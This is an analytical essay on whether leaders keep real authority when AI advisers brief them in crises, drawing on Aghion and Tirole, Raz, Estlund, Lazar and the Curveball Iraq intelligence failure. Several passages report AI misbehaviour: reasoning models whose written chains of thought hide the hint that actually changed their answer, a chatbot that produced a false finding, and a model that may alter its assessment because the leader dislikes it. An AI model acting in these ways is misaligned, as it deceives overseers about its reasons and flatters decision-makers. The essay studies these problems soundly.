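Suppose an attentive leader works out the answers to half the questions that reach her, and her adviser works out the answers to 60 per cent. The adviser decides when only the adviser has an answer, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If an overloaded leader with the same legal authority works out the answers to only one question in ten, and her AI-equipped adviser does so for 95 per cent, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

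| | Attentive leader | Overloaded leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader informed (E) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Adviser informed (e) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Leader decides | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Adviser decides, (1 − E)e | 0.30 | 0.855 |
| Neither knows, nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.045 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured E for a president. The bottom row illustrates how a better-informed adviser reduces the chance that nobody knows enough to propose anything. That lack of knowledge sometimes keeps governments out of trouble.

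A leader who loses real authority need not be worse off. Let α be the chance that she and the adviser favour the same project, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In the simplest version of the model, the adviser's favourite project gives her the full value of her own favourite if they agree, and nothing if they don't. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, her expected gain as a share of that full value is E + (1 − E)eα. If α is 0.8, the attentive leader gets 0.74 and the overloaded one 0.78, so the leader with less real authority does slightly better. If α is 0.5, the attentive leader gets 0.65 and the overloaded one 0.53. Their gains are equal when α is about 0.72. A leader whose interests match the adviser's closely enough therefore gains by approving, and it is reasonable for her to accept the loss of control.

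The model also accounts for the drift over time. The leader's benefit from investigating for herself is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.8, a rise in e from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts that benefit from 0.52 to 0.24, so a sensible leader will investigate less as her adviser improves. She will also investigate less when the matter is urgent.

### Refusing every option

A leader can refuse any proposal. Aghion and Tirole allow for this, but they assume that the adviser's proposal is never worse for her than doing nothing, so an uninformed leader has no reason to refuse. That assumption is fair for many business projects but poor for war. Suppose a proposal she would not have chosen harms her nine times as much as a good one benefits her. She should then approve without checking only if α, the probability that the proposal is one she would have chosen, is above 0.9. If the harm is a hundred times the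 benefit, α has to be above 0.99. A president who knows little and has much to lose should therefore refuse often, which reduces the adviser's real authority.

In a crisis, though, doing nothing may also be disastrous, and the leader learns how disastrous from the same AI analysis. The prime minister in the border crisis would happily have done nothing if the summary had not included such a high estimate of the chance of attack.

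A footnote in the paper suggests that if one of the projects would do real harm, the leader can withhold approval until the adviser shows that the proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the leader can verify once she has it. She can't verify soft information, so she can take it only as a suggestion. The prime minister could have refused to call up anyone until somebody showed that the brigades had brought ammunition, and an official would then have gone looking for the consulate's note. An opaque analysis turns hard information into soft, and a forecast of the neighbour's intentions was already soft.

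Aghion and Tirole also assume that an adviser who has learned nothing will say so, because a bad project would hurt the adviser too. A bad project does not hurt a chatbot, and the one in the ship case produced a false finding. If a system always proposes something and an uninformed leader always approves, the system's proposal is adopted with probability 1 − E. For the attentive leader, this happens in half of all decisions, and in two-fifths of those the system had learned nothing.

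### Whether anything could count against this view

Critics can say that supporters of this view have made it impossible to refute, because they can dismiss a leader's approval of AI advice as a rubber stamp and a refusal as done for show.

The model supports the critics on approvals. A leader overrules the adviser only when she is informed and the two favour different projects, which happens for a share E(1 − α) of proposals. A leader who investigates every proposal and whose adviser agrees with her 98 per cent of the time will overrule 2 per cent of them. So will a leader who investigates a tenth of proposals and whose adviser agrees with him 80 per cent of the time. An outsider who counted approvals could not tell these leaders apart, even though the first knows which project she prefers on every decision and the second on only one in ten.

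Niu's own statistics have the same problem. Niu compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024 and found that when a government put more of its services online, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in that country the following year. Digital bureaucracies might hide failures or have fewer of them, and Niu concedes that the data cannot show which. The result is also statistically weak, and it concerns which failures the public hears about, which is only indirectly related to a head of government's authority.

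But the view can be tested. If a leader has lost real authority, she should approve bad recommendations about as often as good ones, and staff could check this by planting errors in an exercise. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whose interests the decisions serve and whose favour people in the organisation seek. If agencies start lobbying over the settings of a ranking system and stop lobbying the president, authority has probably moved. They would also count how often leaders overrule their advisers, correcting for proposals that advisers never made because they expected a refusal. A leader who knowingly leaves small matters to others shouldn't count as having lost real authority, because she could have refused.

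The ship case is mixed by these standards. The commanders behaved as if approval had become routine, but other officials could still have refused. Nobody outside the government knows how many false reports went through untraced.

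## When deferring to an AI adviser is legitimate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader can gain by approving proposals she hasn't checked, provided her adviser wants much the same things she does. The model doesn't address whether she is entitled to do so when other people will bear most of the harm from her mistakes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz studied the closely related question of how anyone can be right to follow another's judgment in place of their own. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is legitimate when following it helps people act better on reasons they already have. He called this the service conception of authority, and he restated it and replied to critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). If it extends to machines, a leader who defers to an AI system she cannot check may be using her authority well.

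### Raz's conditions, applied to a bluff

Suppose a rival government threatens to blockade an island that a president has promised to defend, unless she withdraws her patrol ships by the next evening. An AI system estimates an 85 per cent chance that the rival is bluffing. The president thinks the threat is real, and nobody on her staff can work out how the system arrived at its figure.

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its instructions on the reasons that already apply to the people who will follow them. For the president, those include what a blockade would do to the islanders and how many sailors might die in a fight. Suppose the developers once adjusted the system to raise fewer alarms because duty officers had complained about being woken. Part of the 85 per cent would then come from the officers' wish to sleep, which is no reason for the president to leave her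 ships where they are. The system would not satisfy the dependence thesis, and nobody could tell this from the figure.

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is usually shown to be legitimate by showing that a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she follows it than if she follows her own judgment. The same adviser can therefore have authority over one person and none over another. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Likewise, a president who spent ten years as ambassador in the rival's capital may do better by trusting her own reading of the threat, while a successor who has never been there may do better by trusting the AI system's.

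According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a legitimate instruction replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. He compares this to arbitration. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator can't treat the ruling as one more consideration and keep arguing, because the arbitrator has already weighed their reasons and they would be counting them twice. They can still reject the ruling if the arbitrator was drunk or bribed, or if important new evidence turns up. A president who gave an AI system's output this status would not weigh the embassy's cables again if the system had already taken them into account. She could still consider a call from the ambassador that came an hour after the system ran.

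There is an arithmetical case for a president deferring to an AI system even when she disagrees with it, though that is a lot to ask of her. Suppose the system correctly judges whether an adversary is bluffing 80 per cent of the time and the president does so 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 crises they would agree in 56. In the other 44, the system would be right 32 times and the president 12 times. If she followed her own view in every disagreement, she would be right 60 times in 100, the same as without the system. If she overrode it in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she would be right 70 times. She can do better than the system's 80 only if she can identify disagreements in which she is right more than half the time.

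Raz left room for a person to correct an authority's clear mistakes and still defer to it on everything else, because she can do this without redoing its work. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may show no sign of it until somebody adds up the column again. If an AI system's assessment names a rival admiral who died last year, a president can set that detail aside. If the system has misjudged what the rival government wants, she may have no way to notice, even though that mistake could start a war.

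Raz's service conception also requires that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself, a condition he gave particular attention in 2006. Choosing a spouse fails this condition, since most people would rather choose for themselves even if a wiser person would choose better. The question of whether the rival is bluffing meets it, since nobody gains anything from the president reaching a wrong answer unaided. The question of whether the island is worth a war is much more like choosing a spouse. A people that governs itself may reasonably want to make that choice, or have somebody it elected make it, even if the choice is sometimes bad. So the service conception supports deferring on the estimate of the rival's intentions much more readily than on the decision to go to war.

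### When advice works as a directive

An estimate that a rival is bluffing is advice, not an instruction. Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, has used this distinction to argue against Raz. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) discusses Darwall's main example, in which a financial expert tells you how to save for retirement. You might do best to follow her advice exactly, and even to treat it as an order, but she has no right to order you to save. Raz conceded in 2010 that expertise supports authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate.

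On this account, an AI adviser has no more right to a president's obedience than the retirement expert has to yours. A president who ignores a good estimate may be foolish, but she isn't disobeying anyone. Peter notes, however, that there is also de facto authority, which people treat as replacing their own reasons even though it has no right to. A system that only produces estimates can gain this kind of authority.

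Suppose the president has told her staff that she will keep the ships in place if the chance of a bluff is above 80 per cent. The AI system estimates 85 per cent, and nobody has another estimate. She chose the threshold, but the system's estimate now settles the decision. If her ambassador had put the chance at 40 per cent, she would have had to decide between the two estimates, and the system's would have served as advice.

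An AI system's advice doesn't become a directive just because a president can't see how the system works. She can rely on a system she doesn't understand if it has a tested record, as she can with radar. If she can't assess either its reasons or its record, she can't judge how much weight to give its estimate. She can only accept or disregard it, and she will probably accept it if she has nothing else to go on.

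If the president treated the AI's output as a command, nobody would be left to hold responsibility for following it. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, argues that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes from the subordinate to the superior. Software can't be answerable for anything, as Nichols accepted of his agents, so it couldn't take on that responsibility. The president therefore has to treat the output as advice, even when she intends to follow it.

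Peter uses the philosopher David Enoch's idea of triggering a reason to describe one kind of case in which an expert's instruction can bind. A driver always has a reason to stop if someone steps onto a crossing, and a pedestrian who steps out triggers that reason. Likewise, drivers already have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, and a rule that names the side tells them how to act on it. Something similar could happen in a crisis. If five allies had agreed to raise their alert levels together whenever a shared warning system reported a launch, each would have a reason to act on the report beyond its accuracy, because the others would be relying on it. That reason comes from the agreement, however, and covers only what the allies agreed to do.

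### Whose reasons count

Unlike someone saving for her own retirement, the president is supposed to act on reasons that come from the interests of her citizens and, on most views, of the islanders and the rival's people too. Under the normal justification thesis, the test is therefore whether her deferring would better serve the people she governs.

This change sometimes strengthens the argument for deference. A president may be reluctant to withdraw the ships because she faces an election in the spring or the rival's leader once humiliated her at a summit. Neither reason applies to her citizens. A system that knew nothing of the election could serve them better than she would, as a judge with no stake in a case does.

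A private person who hands all her investment decisions to a computer gives up only her own say, but a president can't waive the citizens' interest in deciding for themselves. According to *Public Conception of Political Authority*, an official has legitimate authority when she acts "in our name" and not merely for our benefit, which requires her decisions to reflect the citizens' perspective. Citizens have no distinctive perspective on whether a rival has loaded its ships, but they do have one on what they would risk for an island. A president who let an AI system decide how much to risk would be acting for their benefit at best, and not in their name.

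Critics of Raz think his theory has trouble with democracy in general. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test of whether a democratic government is legitimate. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If good results were all that mattered, a benevolent and competent dictator would count as legitimate. In his 2006 essay, Raz discusses the objection that he overlooked a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply it.

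The critics seem right that a president needs more than good results to have a right to rule. This weakens the argument about AI advisers less than it might seem, because her election already gives her that right. Raz's service conception is needed here only to explain when someone who holds power legitimately may let another judgment replace her own, and it explains that better than it explains the right to rule.

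### Whether the systems judge better

None of this supports deference unless the system does judge better. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, tests this by giving language models and people the same questions about future events. It keeps adding questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen them in training. Some, including questions about foreign affairs, come from forecasting platforms. Others are about how public data series will change, such as counts of violent incidents in armed conflicts. In the original comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters beat the best model by a margin that chance would very rarely produce.

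The margin has since narrowed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published an update using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. After adjustment for question difficulty, the institute's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in a field of several hundred.

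An argument against deference should therefore not depend on machines forecasting worse than the best people, since they may already forecast as well. A president is also unlikely to be a superforecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the political predictions of 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that they often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. The normal justification thesis compares the system with this president and her staff, who are weaker forecasters than the people it was tested against.

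Good scores on such tests may still be weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis, partly because crises are rare. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time would handle three crises correctly about one time in three, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would do so about three times in four, so the better system is only about twice as likely to produce a perfect record. Peter gives the example of a panicking flight attendant who shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off a burning plane. The passengers obeyed him and the result was good, but he lacked legitimate authority because he did not know what he was doing. After three crises, a president can't tell whether her system's advice was reliable or, like the attendant's instructions, just happened to work.

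More test questions wouldn't fully solve this, because a tournament asks whether something will happen by a given date, when everyone can check the answer. The president needs to know what will happen if her ships stay and what will happen if they leave, and she will only see one of those outcomes. If she withdraws them, the rival has no reason to start the blockade, and she may never learn whether it would have. Her decision also changes the outcome, since a rival that sees the ships stay may carry out a threat it had meant as a bluff.

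A system can also be accurate on average and still make the errors that matter most. Suppose 90 of 100 threats are bluffs. A system that gives every threat a 90 per cent chance of being a bluff earns a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent, but it can't help the president tell real threats from bluffs. If she acts on its forecasts, she stands firm every time, is right 90 times and ignores all ten real threats. Suppose that on her own she would recognise eight of the ten, but would also back down needlessly before 30 bluffs. She would be right only 68 times. If ignoring a real threat does 20 times as much harm as a needless withdrawal, her mistakes would do 70 units of harm and the system's would do 200. Her own judgement would therefore serve her citizens better, even though it is less accurate.

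A president has fairly strong grounds for deferring to an AI adviser on questions that come up often and have clear answers, such as whether fighting in a border province will increase next month. Nobody has the track record needed to justify deferring on whether a particular leader is bluffing this week, and a much better model would still lack one.

### Knowing better and having the right to direct

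Darwall would object even if the record existed. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. If you would do better by obeying someone, you have a reason to act as if she were in charge, but that doesn't put her in charge, just as the benefits of believing something don't make it true. For Darwall, a person has the authority to direct you only if you are answerable to her, and that requires a relationship in which people can hold one another to account.

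Peter accepts the difference between advice and authority but thinks experts can still have authority. People can be accountable to the truth as well as to each other, and they deserve blame for ignoring readily available evidence. So an expert's directive can bind them when the expertise is real and the directive triggers a reason they already had. But Peter thinks expertise soon reaches its limits in politics, where the facts are hard to establish and people disagree reasonably about values. In such cases, a decision is legitimate because people have agreed who will make it and can hold that person to account.

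When a crisis depends on whether an adversary is bluffing, there seems to be no expertise to defer to. If so, the president's claim to decide is strongest where the AI system has the least track record, even if she is a poor judge of bluffs. Her claim is weaker on routine questions. Peter holds that ignoring available expertise makes a decision less legitimate, so a president who dismissed a well-tested forecast because she was the one voters had elected would also be making a mistake.

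In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy, and asks anyone who claims to rule on that basis, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Few citizens have consented to their government in that way, so Estlund instead requires that its justification be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He does not count the views of people who are, for instance, crazy or vicious as qualified.

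In our example, the president is free to take the system's advice, as a patient is free to take her doctor's, but the president's decision affects the whole country. "The system knows best" would justify the result to citizens only if none of them could reasonably doubt it. They could doubt it because of the company that built the system, the data behind it or the three crises in its record. Estlund made the same point about economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He wrote that he didn't need to show that the doubts were correct, only that reasonable people could hold them.

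Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. His reply has some force here. If an AI system had done well in public tests for 20 years, on questions like the one at hand, doubts about it would start to look less reasonable, and it would be hard to tell from Estlund's test when they stopped counting. The test also doesn't stop citizens from accepting such a system through their legislature, after which the president would be following a procedure they had approved.

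Estlund's comparison with juries suggests what that procedure would need. People should respect a jury's verdict even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to reach the truth in a way the public can accept. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would have to respect the result. If a president hears the system's estimate and the ambassador's doubts and then decides wrongly, her decision deserves respect for the same reason the mistaken verdict does. If she signs whatever the system produces, the only justification for her decision is the system's accuracy, which nobody has tested by cross-examination.

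### Deferring in what one believes

Darwall and Estlund ask who may direct whom. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), defends deference at an earlier point, when a person is deciding what is true. She applies Raz's structure to belief instead of action. In her view, if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself, the fact that the other person believes it should replace her own reasons on the question, not just be added to them.

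A president can defer to an AI system about a rival's intentions without giving it any right to command her, which answers the objection that expertise doesn't confer authority. But if she believes the rival is bluffing only because of the system's output, and has already decided what she would do in that case, she has deferred on the action as well. The distinction between believing and obeying protects her authority only if she still has something to decide after she accepts the system's assessment.

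The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to recognise an outrageous claim. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, much as a jury treats an expert witness. Raz's allowance for clear mistakes partly answers this objection, since a president could keep enough background knowledge to reject the claim about the dead admiral, but it doesn't help with a large mistake that seems plausible.

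Zagzebski's own conditions are hard for an AI system to meet. The president must herself judge, with care, that the system is more reliable than she is, so she needs evidence about it even if she can't follow its reasoning. A feeling that it is usually right is not enough, especially given automation bias. Zagzebski also bases trust in other people partly on their having the same faculties and desire for truth that lead us to trust ourselves. A president can assume this of her ambassador but not of a language model, so her trust in the model would have to rest almost entirely on its record. Someone who thinks only reliability matters won't object to this, but in a crisis the president doesn't have that record.

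### Explaining the decision to citizens

A president could meet every condition discussed so far and still face an objection from citizens who did not know she was deferring to an AI. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governing power has to meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. He rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to power.

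To show why authorisation has to be public, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. If one of them tells you to pick up some rubbish, neither of you can establish that the town appointed him, so he has given you no reason to obey and the town's attempt to give him authority has failed. If a president quietly made it her rule to follow the AI system, everyone would at least know that voters chose her. But they chose her to exercise judgment, and they would have had no chance to approve or reject her rule.

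Lazar mostly has in mind software that governments and companies use on the public, to allocate welfare or police online speech. An AI estimate of a rival's intentions doesn't govern citizens directly, but it shapes how the president uses the most dangerous power they have given her. Lazar's argument therefore seems to apply at least as strongly here.

Lazar's requirement is flexible enough to apply in a crisis, when no government can publish its reading of an enemy. He wants explanations to be possible on request, not attached to every decision, and he allows a government to justify a decision system as a whole where explaining each case is impractical. A government could say which questions it puts to the system, how it tests it and who can override it, without disclosing the 85 per cent. Members of the legislature could see more in closed session.

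According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar also expects those in power to show that a system's training data are appropriate evidence, that the system is robust, and that it can reach the right decisions for the right reasons. A government could document the data and run the robustness tests, but it could not show that an opaque system reaches its conclusions for the right reasons, because its own staff don't know what the reasons are.

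Some philosophers would reject Lazar's starting point because they think a government can be legitimate even when ordinary observers can't tell that it is. They may be right about legitimacy in the abstract, but voters still have to decide whether to keep a president who stood firm over the island. Voters can't judge how she used her authority unless they know that the estimate came from the AI system and that she had doubted it.

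## Is AI analysis harder to check than secret intelligence?

People who think leaders keep control see an AI assessment as one more report that a president cannot check. A secret report usually hides who supplied the information, and a leader who asks may be told that the source is too sensitive to discuss, so an opaque model may be no harder to check than an anonymous spy. The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons is a good test of this argument because investigators later read the documents behind it and interviewed hundreds of officials.

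### The Iraq estimate and Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. American troops invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no nuclear programme, no mobile plants and no substantial stockpiles. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to explain the mistake. *Case Study*, the first chapter of its 2005 report, covers Iraq.

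The claim about mobile plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, whom the Americans called Curveball. German intelligence officers interviewed him and passed what he told them to the Pentagon, which sent almost 100 reports to the other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the CIA question him, saying he refused to speak to Americans.

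Readers of the estimate could see little of this. The estimate attributed the mobile plants to several sources and called Curveball credible. "Credible" apparently meant only that the plants he described were technically plausible, but a president would take it to mean that analysts trusted him. The president's daily digest made this worse, because repeated short items on one subject looked like fresh confirmation even when they all came from one source. Bush could not see how thin the evidence was, just as he could not have seen it in a chatbot's summary.

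His officials were in a different position. For three of the four questions below, somebody already knew enough before the war to raise doubts.

| Question | Who could have answered before the war | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|
| How many people reported the mobile plants? | The analysts, who had about 100 reports from Curveball and one each from three others | One of the three was already a known fabricator, and another withdrew his account in October 2003 |
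| Has any American met Curveball? | One defence officer, who met him in May 2000 and noticed his hangover and his excellent English, which the Germans had said he did not speak | CIA officers questioned him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made it all up |
| Do satellite pictures fit his account? | Two foreign services, which noticed in 2001 that a wall blocked the trailers' route | The wall was six feet high, and Curveball could not explain it |
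| Did he see the 1998 accident he described? | Probably nobody the Americans could reach | He was outside Iraq in 1998, and his employer had fired him in 1995 |

A leader could also have asked what the Germans thought of their own source. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, recalled a lunch that autumn at which a German representative called Curveball "crazy" and worried that he was a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), the German later denied calling him a fabricator and said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Either version would have justified a warning to the White House.

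Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued at a CIA meeting in December that nobody should rely on Curveball. She lost the argument to an analyst whom the meeting's organizer considered the master of the case. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then spent several days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He kept Curveball's claims because nobody had told him about the doubts. Drumheller said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but both denied it.

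Better questions would have weakened the claim about mobile plants without revealing what Iraq had. Only a few of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt the weapons programmes. People can also reason in ways that no evidence will correct, and analysts had become hard to persuade. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes identical in size and material to those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, most agencies decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium and that the rockets were a cover story.

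### Rules for showing the evidence

A law Congress passed in 2004 led to written standards for American analysts (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate what a source reported from what they assume, consider other explanations, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. An analyst who thinks colleagues have broken the rules can complain to an ombudsman. Under these rules, analysts would have had to write in the Iraq estimate that the claim about mobile plants depended on one man whom the agencies had never been able to question.

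McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, asks what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of these standards. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces the facts with an interpretation. It should list what the team saw, cite a source for the idea that people drive this way to escape surveillance, and revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

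A well-designed tool could track sources better than the agencies did in 2002, by linking every sentence to its sources and showing that a hundred reports came from one man. In May of that year the Pentagon's intelligence service declared one of Curveball's supposed corroborators a fabricator, but it did not attach the notice to the man's report. Analysts had to remember the notice, and by July they were using the report again. An official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on Powell's speech without realising that the speech used that source. The commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way of tracking the sources behind a finished paper.

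The agencies have begun to write rules of this kind. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard on how analysts must cite public and commercial data, including material from AI services, according to Federal News Network. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes staff responsible for analysis they produce with AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its findings. It also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has substantially shaped what they are reading. Agencies may omit this notice to protect operations, sources or security, which are common concerns in a crisis. The directive covers only the intelligence agencies, so it would not apply to a president who puts his own questions to a public chatbot.

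### Asking for reasons

Curveball's story collapsed when CIA officers finally questioned him about the wall. A leader can question a human analyst in the same way, and may learn something that nobody wrote down. The officer who met Curveball in 2000 told colleagues informally about Curveball's hangover, but did not e-mail senior managers about it until the day before Powell's speech. Human analysts differ from models in kind here, and have the advantage, because a model can pass on only what is in its training, its instructions and the documents it can reach.

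AI models can explain their answers on request, and many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps reflect what produced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether the written steps mention it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint in such cases less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). If a briefing model behaved this way, a planted rumour could change its forecast while its explanation cited only satellite pictures.

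The research is less bleak than that figure suggests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the experiment tried only one type of hint, on multiple-choice questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the written steps tended to be faithful when the model needed them to get the answer. But it also cites work in which models kept writing out reasons long after they had settled on an answer.

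This suggests that a leader can trust a model's reasoning more on some questions than on others. A model has to do sums to calculate when a fleet will run out of fuel, and an officer can check them line by line. But when it puts the chance of a bluff at 85 per cent, it may have reached that figure before writing any reasons. This is an inference, because the experiments used exam questions rather than intelligence reports.

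People also misremember why they believe things, so AI models and analysts differ only in how unreliable their explanations are. But staff can test a model's explanation by removing evidence and running the model again, which they cannot do with an analyst who has already read that evidence. *Position* (2026) describes tests that change the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and check whether the model's answer changes as its reasoning implies. For example, if an intercepted phone call is given as the basis for an 85 per cent forecast, staff can delete the call and run the model several more times. If the forecast stays near 85 per cent, the call was not decisive.

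### Records and confidence

A model's record should be easier to establish than an analyst's, because a model can answer hundreds of old questions in an afternoon, while hardly anyone could find and score every judgment an analyst has made. But little public record exists of how well models handle foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for this purpose. Seven of those used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy* and the computer game *Civilization*. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments and suppliers may run secret tests, but a leader would still have to know that the tests exist and what they covered. Suppliers also update their models, so a good record may belong to an earlier version.

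Public tests of AI models can be useful, but their results are hard to interpret. In one of the larger tests, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave 400 scenarios to eight language models. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, all eight were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds add that some models, including Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2, chose escalation more often than others, including versions of Claude and GPT. Developers have since replaced these models, and current ones may not lean the same way.

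The test can't show how often each country ought to escalate, so some of the gap might reflect differences in their positions. But a president would be unlikely to notice the gap, because she would ask only about her own country. Her staff could look for it by swapping the two countries' names in the question and running the model again. CSIS tested the models on its scenarios with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs, more than any human adviser would answer. AI and secret intelligence therefore differ only in degree in how easily their track records can be checked, and AI's could be easier to check if governments did the testing.

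Analysts' wording about Iraq's biological weapons grew firmer over two years, although Curveball remained the main source. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq was making biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that production was continuing. In September 2002 the agency's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units, and the October estimate expressed high confidence that the weapons programme was active.

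The standards now give each phrase a range, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95. They also separate probability from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and everyone can be highly confident in that figure. An analyst relying on one rumour might also give a 50 per cent chance that a rival leader is seriously ill. Only the second figure gives officials a reason to look for more evidence.

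A reader cannot tell these cases apart when a model prints "50 per cent", and asking the model how confident it is produces another output that nobody has checked. AI has an advantage on questions where its past forecasts can be compared with what happened. If events that a system rates at 85 per cent happen only 70 per cent of the time, staff can correct its future figures. Human analysts' probabilities can be corrected the same way if someone has collected enough of them, so this difference is also one of degree.

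### When advisers share a mistake

Agreement between advisers is much weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. If two advisers each get one yes-or-no question in five wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 4 per cent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each adviser's error rate. For these advisers, that is 12 per cent when ρ is 0.5 and 20 per cent when ρ is 1.

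When two advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 94 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. If the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.5, it is right 86 per cent of the time, and if ρ is 1, the second adviser adds nothing. A leader who hears two briefers agree cannot tell which of these cases she is in.

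Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments could fail at the same time if they buy from the same suppliers or use closely related models, though they haven't measured this risk. The CSIS results hint at it. The eight models differed in how much escalation they recommended, but all leaned the same way on which countries should escalate, so a government that consulted all eight would have found no disagreement about which countries should do so.

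Intelligence services share mistakes too. Several of America's allies also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, and at least one other foreign service was receiving Curveball's reports. The difference is again one of degree, but it could be large if governments depend on a few models. A government can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by buying from different suppliers and having one team work without the software, but it usually can't do this once a crisis has started.

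### Blame and tampering

Unlike software, human analysts can lose their jobs over a bad judgment, but Curveball's case shows that accountable people don't always check. The Pentagon service that circulated his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth. The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible. Henoch recalled that when she told the head of the CIA's clandestine service about her doubts, he said the judgment belonged to the analysts. He did not remember the meeting but agreed with the principle.

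Fear of blame can also delay a correction. By the end of October 2003, analysts who had investigated in Iraq were calling Curveball's reports false, but the CIA did not recall them until May 2004. Some analysts said that managers worried about how the recall would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. A model has no reputation to protect and can be prompted to argue against its own assessment at any time, but it may also change the assessment merely because the leader dislikes it. Henoch, who had a stake in being right, began one e-mail about Curveball with the words "Although no one asked", and a system that only answers questions would not have sent it.

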